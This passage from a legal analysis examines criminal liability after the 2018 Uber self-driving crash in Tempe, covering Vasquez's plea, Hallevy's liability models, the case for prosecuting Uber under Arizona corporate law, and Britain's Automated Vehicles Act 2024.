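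The offence was an undesignated felony, so the court could reclassify it as a misdemeanour if she completed probation. The three-year term would have ended in July 2026 unless the court changed it. There appears to be no public report of whether she completed probation or the court reclassified the offence.

Endangerment in Arizona means recklessly exposing another person to a substantial risk of imminent death or physical injury. Unlike negligent homicide, it does not require proof that the defendant caused a death. Because of Vasquez's plea, the court therefore did not have to decide whether an attentive driver would have stopped in time. Taking her eyes off the road could endanger a pedestrian even if nobody could have avoided this collision.

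The mental element also differs. Recklessness requires consciously disregarding a known risk, which criminal negligence does not. Vasquez formally admitted to a more blameworthy state of mind than prosecutors had first alleged, in return for a much lighter sentence. Lawyers often choose the offence in a plea bargain for the sentence it carries, so the plea is weak evidence of what she was thinking.

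Vasquez's plea set no legal precedent, although Gizmodo reported that it put to rest a long debate over who was responsible for the crash. Courts create precedent when they decide disputed questions of law, usually on appeal, and here the parties had agreed on the result. No court decided how much attention the law can demand from someone supervising a self-driving car, or whether jurors should compare that person with an ordinary driver.

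The plea also meant that no jury heard from the Uber employee who had called the police, and no defence lawyer cross-examined the managers who removed the second operator. When Herzberg's daughter sued Arizona, the state had partly blamed Uber, arguing that the company was liable for its employee's conduct. The suit was dismissed.

### Whether Vasquez was fairly blamed

Shortly after prosecutors announced the charge in 2020, VentureBeat reported that Andrew Selbst, a law professor at UCLA, thought the case could go either way. A court might hold the operator liable for failing to be more vigilant than people can manage. Or it might find that failure reasonable, because an average person cannot stay alert all the time or react quickly enough. The first outcome would make Vasquez an example of what the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who absorbs the blame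 for a system they had limited control over.

Selbst's *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020) is mainly about civil negligence, not Hallevy's models. It distinguishes AI predictions that nobody can check at the time, such as which treatment will suit a particular patient, from the output of a car's vision system, which a person can check by looking through the windscreen. Selbst argues that blaming users for missing undetectable errors would turn negligence into strict liability. Vasquez, however, did not need to understand why the software had misclassified Herzberg in order to brake. Her difficulty was staying attentive, and on that point Selbst's argument could support either blaming or excusing her.

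Marc Green, a human-factors specialist, takes Vasquez's side more firmly. In *Death By Uber 1*, he criticises the police for judging her with data about conventional drivers, when people who supervise automated cars are less vigilant and react more slowly. He argues in *Death By Uber 4* that no one could concentrate on the same monotonous road for 73 laps. He thinks it matters little whether Vasquez was watching Hulu or reading Slack, and that investigators should have asked what made her comfortable looking away for so long. His answer is that 72 uneventful laps had taught her that nothing would happen. JOLT Digest, a Harvard publication on law and technology, similarly argues that the law cannot require someone to step in just when automation has left them least able to.

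Green concludes that "some normal drivers would not have avoided the collision" and that prosecutors should not have charged Vasquez. The second claim does not quite follow from the first. A few attentive drivers might have hit Herzberg, but that would not show that a reasonable person would have spent most of the preceding six seconds looking down. Green's point about vigilance is more persuasive because it bears on whether her lapse was a gross deviation for someone in her job.

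Green also says that the car failed to ask Vasquez to take over in time, which a car at the level of automation he assumes should do. But Uber employed her to watch for failures the software missed. She had spent a week on a training track where instructors programmed cars to make mistakes and recruits had to take control quickly. Operators earned about $20 to $24 an hour. A poster in the garage warned them not to look at their phones.

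Flavio Beltran, an operator whom Uber had fired for taking a photograph at the wheel, told Wired that Vasquez's conduct was far worse than his. The *Phoenix New Times* took the defence motion seriously but still said she should have seen Herzberg sooner.

The evidence makes it difficult to argue that Vasquez did her job properly. It is less clear that her failure was gross enough to be criminal, because the NTSB regarded prolonged distraction as a typical effect of the work. A jury could reasonably have convicted her of negligent homicide if it believed she was watching television, or acquitted her if it accepted her account of the phones.

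### The legal basis of the case

Prosecutors charged Vasquez for her own failure to watch the road. They did not allege that the car had committed an offence or ask the court to attribute the software's conduct to her. The software's errors were part of the circumstances in which she had to take care. The allegation of a dangerous instrument fits this approach because it treats the car as an object that a defendant uses. Her lawyers argued that she had behaved as a reasonable operator would and that Uber had created the danger. They did not rely on Hallevy's models either.

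## What the outcome shows about the two models that target people

Prosecutors and defence lawyers did not use Hallevy's models in the Tempe case, and most later writers have not used them either. Singh and Singh (December 2025) describe both but do not apply the models to the crash. Still, enough facts are public to apply the two models in which the offender is a person.

### Using a machine to commit a crime

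The perpetration-via-another model applies only when someone uses the machine to commit an offence. Vasquez didn't do that. Uber had put her in the car to stop it from hitting people, and even on the prosecution's account, her fault was watching television while it drove. Uber had no criminal purpose either, since it sent the car around Tempe to test its software.

The model therefore applies to neither of them, but this does not refute it, because Hallevy said that it does not suit an offence that nobody wrote the software to commit. A case in which someone deliberately used a self-driving car to kill would be a real test. The Tempe case suggests that the model will rarely apply to road deaths, because most are accidents.

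Arizona has its own rule on innocent agents. Under the Arizona Legislature's *13-303. Criminal liability based upon conduct of another*, a person is criminally liable for conduct they cause someone else to engage in if they have the mental state that the offence requires, whether or not the other person is capable of forming it. This is broader than Hallevy's model in one respect, because negligent homicide requires only criminal negligence, so a prosecutor would not have to prove intent.

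But the agent must be "another person", and Arizona's definition of a person does not mention machines. The definition, as quoted in *State v. Far West Water & Sewer Inc* (Arizona Court of Appeals, 2010), does include any entity that can hold an interest in property. A car cannot own anything, so it cannot be an innocent agent in Arizona.

The doctrine of innocent agents is arguably not needed to convict someone who uses a robot to commit a crime. Counsel Stack's *Criminal liability based upon conduct* (2026) sets out a provision under which people can be guilty through their own conduct, someone else's, or both. A programmer who makes a robot burn down a factory has arguably committed arson by their own conduct, with the robot as the means. Hallevy's comparison between a robot and a burglar's screwdriver supports this reading, since a burglar who uses a screwdriver can be convicted without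 the doctrine.

Uber did set a person to work, Vasquez, and another part of section 13-303 fits that relationship better. If an offence involves causing a result, such as a death, someone who commands another person to engage in the conduct that causes it can also be guilty, provided they had the culpability the offence requires for that result. A manager who sent Vasquez out alone, and was criminally negligent about the risk of a death, might fall within that rule without any theory of AI. The manager's lawyer would reply that Herzberg died because Vasquez looked away from the road, which Uber had forbidden. Much would depend on whether a court saw the relevant conduct as looking away or as running the test with one operator.

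### Failing to foresee a death

In one branch of the natural-probable-consequence model, a human plans a crime and the machine commits a different one. Section 13-303 has a similar rule for human accomplices, who are liable for further offences that were a natural and probable, or reasonably foreseeable, consequence of the first. Those words are not in Justia's *§13-303 Criminal liability based upon conduct of another* (2005), so the legislature added them later. The rule requires a first offence and a human partner in it, and nobody in Tempe had planned an offence.

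Arizona judges would probably not extend the rule to machines. In 1992 the state's supreme court refused to hold conspirators liable for their partners' foreseeable crimes without the legislature's authorisation, according to PastPaperHero's *State ex rel. Woods v. Cohen*. Hallevy's extension of accomplice law to programmers is a similar step and would also need a statute.

The remaining branch, negligence, fits both possible defendants. Vasquez, as the user, should have foreseen that the car might hit someone if she stopped watching, and Uber's engineers should have foreseen that a car whose software made no allowance for jaywalkers might hit one. Hallevy wrote that negligent homicide would be the most serious charge available in such a case, and prosecutors charged Vasquez with it.

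Prosecutors did not need Hallevy's model to charge the driver with negligent homicide, because that charge does not depend on whether the car itself committed an offence. The model's negligence branch adds no grounds for a charge and does not reduce what a prosecutor must prove. It is useful in practice as a reminder to consider the programmers as well as the driver. Polk does not appear to have done this, as the letter refers only to the corporation and the driver.

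The model also leaves out recklessness, which means knowing about a danger and carrying on regardless. In the 2010 article, the human is either careless or planning a crime. Vasquez pleaded guilty to acting recklessly, and some Uber managers may have been reckless too, if the warnings from their own staff reached them. The distinction matters because a reckless killing in Arizona can be manslaughter, and negligent homicide is generally a lesser offence included within it, according to vLex's *§ 6.4 Homicide*. On Hallevy's account, a programmer with no criminal plan would face nothing worse than a negligence charge, even if they had seen the danger clearly.

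Kingston predicted that blame would fall on programmers, vendors or service providers before users, but the only defendant was the user. His exception for users who had received unusually detailed instructions does cover Vasquez, whom Uber had trained for a week to expect the software to fail. That explains why she could be blamed, but it doesn't justify excusing the people ranked above her. The ranking holds up well as a claim about who was best placed to foresee a death, because Uber knew that its software ignored jaywalking and that some of its operators used their phones.

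The order in which blame fell also has a less principled explanation. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, pointed out in *Why Wasn't Uber Charged in a Fatal Self-Driving Car Crash?* that people already understand distracted driving, while prosecutors in a case against Uber would have had to explain both the technology and the company's mistakes.

### The case for prosecuting Uber

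Stamp (2024), in *The Reckless Tolerance of Unsafe Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, argues that Arizona should have prosecuted Uber for negligent homicide. Stamp relies on the state's law of corporate crime rather than Hallevy's models. Arizona's legislators and courts have consistently supported punishing companies for negligent homicide, and Stamp finds it troubling that Uber escaped prosecution despite flawed technology and a "non-existent safety culture". Vasquez's plea ended the only proceedings in which a court might have considered Uber's part in the death, so Stamp offers the article as an alternative forum. Stamp also describes a growing gap between what the law allows and which companies prosecutors charge, and attributes this gap to new technology and the large companies behind it.

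The title echoes the statute. Under the Arizona Legislature's *13-305. Criminal liability of enterprises; definitions*, there are three main ways for a company to commit an offence:

- It fails to carry out a specific duty that the law imposes on it.
- Its directors, or a "high managerial agent", engage in, authorise, solicit, command or recklessly tolerate the criminal conduct.
- Any employee commits the offence while working on its behalf, but only if the offence is minor or its statute expressly covers companies.

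Even if a jury had convicted Vasquez of negligent homicide, Uber would not automatically have been guilty, because the offense is a felony. Prosecutors would normally have needed to show that a high managerial agent was at fault, meaning an officer of the company or someone with comparable authority over its policy.

The case of Far West, the company in the 2010 appeal, shows that Arizona juries will convict on this basis. Far West ran sewage plants in Yuma. In October 2001 a foreperson, Connie Charles, apparently told a worker, James Gamble, to climb into an underground tank and pull out a plug while sewage was flowing in. Gas overcame him, and he and a subcontractor's employee who tried to rescue him died. Far West had no written programme for entering such tanks, and its president admitted that its safety director held the title "in name only". About six months before the deaths, a consultant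 had told the president and the sewage supervisor what procedures and equipment the law required.

Charles pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation, as Vasquez later did, but prosecutors also prosecuted Far West and its president. A jury acquitted Far West of manslaughter but convicted it of negligent homicide and four other felonies, and the judge imposed $1.77 million in fines and penalties. A separate jury convicted the president of two counts of negligent homicide, the Arizona Attorney General's Office (2006) announced. On appeal, Far West argued that only human beings could commit crimes such as manslaughter, but the court rejected this argument.

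Like Far West, Uber's self-driving division lacked a dedicated safety manager, and its staff had warned about the danger. The main difference is that Far West ignored detailed federal rules on entering confined spaces, including rules on training, air testing and rescue equipment. A prosecutor could show a jury each rule the company had broken. No comparable rules existed for how many operators a test car needed or how a company should keep them awake.

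### What stood in the way

Prosecutors would have had to prove that Uber's failings caused the death even though its driver was not watching the road. The simplest test is whether Herzberg would have lived without those failings. Volvo's simulations with Volvo's own braking system switched on are good evidence that she might have. A jury could only guess whether a second employee would have warned the driver in time.

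Courts usually also ask whether a later event broke the causal chain between the defendant's conduct and the death. Uber would have pointed to Vasquez's inattention, but that would have been hard to call unforeseeable, because the company had already caught other operators breaking its phone ban. Far West also denied causing Gamble's death, and the court upheld its conviction even though a foreperson had apparently sent him into the tank.

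Visual Expert argues that Uber had a far better opportunity than Vasquez to prevent the collision, judging by how much time and knowledge each had. This is a sensible way to compare them, but it would not clear either one, since two parties' negligence can cause the same death. The site argues that Herzberg also had a better opportunity than Vasquez to prevent it. In Arizona, a victim's own negligence is not a defence to negligent homicide, but a jury can consider it when deciding whether the defendant was criminally negligent.

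Identifying the responsible managers might have been harder. At Far West, the president and the supervisor who reported to him had devised the company's tank policy. According to PastPaperHero's *State v. Far W. Water & Sewer, Inc*, the appeal court accepted that both could be high managerial agents because they had authority over operations and safety. By that standard, prosecutors would not have had to trace responsibility as far up as Uber's chief executive. The heads of the self-driving division might have been senior enough.

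But to prove reckless tolerance, prosecutors would still have had to show what those people knew. Robbie Miller emailed executives only five days before the crash, so his email could not show that they had tolerated the problem for long. Uber could also have said that it retrained or dismissed every operator it caught with a phone. But it had cameras in the cars and rarely checked the video, and one manager told police that two years earlier Uber had rejected his ideas for keeping operators alert. Prosecutors could instead have argued that senior managers were themselves criminally negligent when they approved the switch to one operator, without having to prove that anyone had tolerated Vasquez's behaviour.

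Before Vasquez's indictment, Phillip Morgan of the University of York wrote in *Autonomous driving, accidents and fatalities…where does responsibility lie?* that it was unlikely that any of Uber's staff other than the driver had committed a criminal act. He named the design and testing teams in particular.

Polk gave no reasons, so it is impossible to say which of these difficulties, if any, decided the matter. Stamp's later article, *A Model of Proactive Regulation for Autonomous Digital Systems* (2025), describes how technology companies can gain influence over the officials who are supposed to police them, partly because the companies know so much more about their products. Such influence could explain a reluctance to prosecute Uber, but Polk had the case because her county did not share Maricopa's connection with the company, and the lack of reasons in her letter is not evidence that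 she was influenced.

### Which of Uber's mistakes belonged to its programmers

Even a successful case against the company would not settle whether any individual engineer was guilty. Marta Bo addresses that question in *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* (2024), which opens with the Uber crash. Bo writes about crimes that people commit with self-driving cars and weapons, and rejects the idea that an AI system can supply either part of an offence. The paper does not follow Hallevy's three models, but its discussion of unintended harm deals with the same subject as the negligence branch.

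Under Bo's test, the programmer must have been able to understand and foresee the risk, and preventing it must have been part of the programmer's job. Bo draws on theories of causation that already take foreseeability into account, including one in the Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law. Under that theory, a negligent person causes a result, in principle, if it falls within the risk they should have been aware of. This makes the time between writing code and a death on the road less of an obstacle to establishing causation.

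Under this test, a badly designed algorithm may make its programmer responsible, but mislabelled training data arguably does not, because the programmer could not foresee the mistakes. Bo also places the design of the driver's displays and alerts outside the programmer's responsibilities. A pedestrian's unforeseeable slip and fall into the road breaks the chain of causation.

Several of the faults in Tempe were in the algorithm's design, including the discarded tracking history and the lack of any allowance for jaywalkers. Herzberg's crossing was unlike a sudden fall because Uber's operators routinely encountered jaywalkers. On Bo's account, the engineers who made those design choices could have been criminally responsible if a court found their negligence serious enough.

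Much of what the NTSB criticised was management rather than programming. Managers removed the second operator and failed to supervise those who remained. An engineer might reasonably have assumed that an alert operator would catch the software's mistakes, and a manager might have assumed that the software would make fewer of them. Bo accepts that "programmer" is a simplification, because many people inside and outside a company share the work, and says that this can make it hard to hold individuals responsible.

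### Objections to the models

Ogunnoiki and Oraegbunam (2022) focus on the same difficulty in the most direct critique of Hallevy, *A Critique of Gabriel Hallevy's Models of Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence*. They imagine a technology company whose 2,000 programmers around the world build a self-driving car, using hardware from a cheap manufacturer with a history of safety violations. The car accidentally kills an old widow. Tracing each line of code to the person who wrote it would be a huge task, and none of the three models would make the hardware manufacturer liable, even if its poor workmanship contributed to her death. Ogunnoiki and Oraegbunam add that anyone can modify open-source code after its release.

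Hallevy could reply that companies can be defendants too. His theory starts from the criminal liability of corporations, and the preface to his 2015 book adds manufacturers to the list of possible offenders. Far West's conviction did not depend on finding one worker who was responsible for everything. He could also say that someone who alters open-source code and puts it in a car becomes a programmer or user themselves, and that the original author is liable only for what that author should have foreseen. These replies work better in law than in practice, because a prosecutor in Arizona still has to find a senior manager at fault, and a big company may have spread the relevant decisions among dozens of them.

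Ogunnoiki and Oraegbunam conclude that the models are a good starting point but cannot apply without changes to existing criminal law. The objection about hardware is weak in the Tempe case because the Volvo came with a braking system that might have saved Herzberg, and Uber's software replaced it.

Lagioia and Sartor (2019), in *AI Systems Under Criminal Law*, raise a different problem, which is that an AI system may do something criminal that no human planned, foresaw or directed, leaving nobody guilty. Their example is the Random Darknet Shopper, a bot that bought random items on a hidden part of the internet and ended up with illegal drugs. The two models that target people can leave this gap whenever the harm was not reasonably foreseeable. Hallevy would fill it by convicting the machine. Another answer is that such gaps are common and accepted in criminal law, since many fatal accidents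 are not crimes, and the victim's family can still sue. Tempe was not such a case, because people inside Uber had foreseen the danger and written it down.

Lagioia and Sartor also require more than the two parts of an offence. They think an offender must be able to recognise reasons for acting and respond to them, because punishment otherwise makes no sense. Hallevy would probably treat a lack of that capacity as something like a defence of infancy or insanity, to be argued after the two parts have been proved. The disagreement hardly affects his other two models, because their human defendants have that capacity.

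### Later prosecutions and laws

As in Tempe, prosecutors in a California case charged the human but not the manufacturer. Shortly before Vasquez's plea, a Tesla owner there pleaded no contest to a homicide charge over deaths that happened while the car's Autopilot system was steering and braking. Widen and Koopman discuss both cases in JURIST, without using Hallevy's models. They write that prosecutors held the drivers ultimately responsible for safety whatever the automation was doing. This was consistent with the few existing precedents, but Widen and Koopman think it ignored automation complacency as an excuse.

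Both companies had told the human to keep watching, Tesla in its owner's manual and Uber in its training. Kingston thought that detailed instructions would expose users to blame, and in these two cases the users were blamed. Widen and Koopman warn that users may still be blamed when the manufacturer says they can stop watching. Mercedes-Benz was preparing to sell a car whose driver could read a book until the system asked for help, but a manufacturer's description of its product does not bind a criminal court. Widen and Koopman also ask whether the manufacturer would be liable if such a car ran a red light and killed someone, and say that legislatures should settle this.

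Britain has gone some way towards doing so. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, as Stamp explains, the person in the driving seat of an authorised car becomes a "user-in-charge" while it drives itself, and prosecutors cannot charge that person with offences arising from how it drives. The immunity ends if the car signals the person to take over and the time allowed runs out. The company that put the car forward for authorisation commits an offence if it gives regulators false or incomplete safety information. The offence is more serious if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of incident and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone. Senior managers can also be liable.

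Under the British offence, unlike the natural-probable-consequence model, a prosecutor would not have to persuade a jury that an engineer should have predicted a death, because the offence lies in what the company failed to tell the regulator. One developer, FiveAI, objected during the consultation that senior managers cannot know every part of such a complex product. Uber was more accommodating in its own 2021 submission, agreeing that developers should bear some responsibility for design, and operators for safe operation on the road.

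The Act would probably not have protected Vasquez. A car counts as travelling autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to stepping in immediately, and Uber employed her to do that monitoring. The immunity is for people in finished, authorised cars. On the Act's wording, a backup driver in a test car like Uber's would still be liable as a driver.
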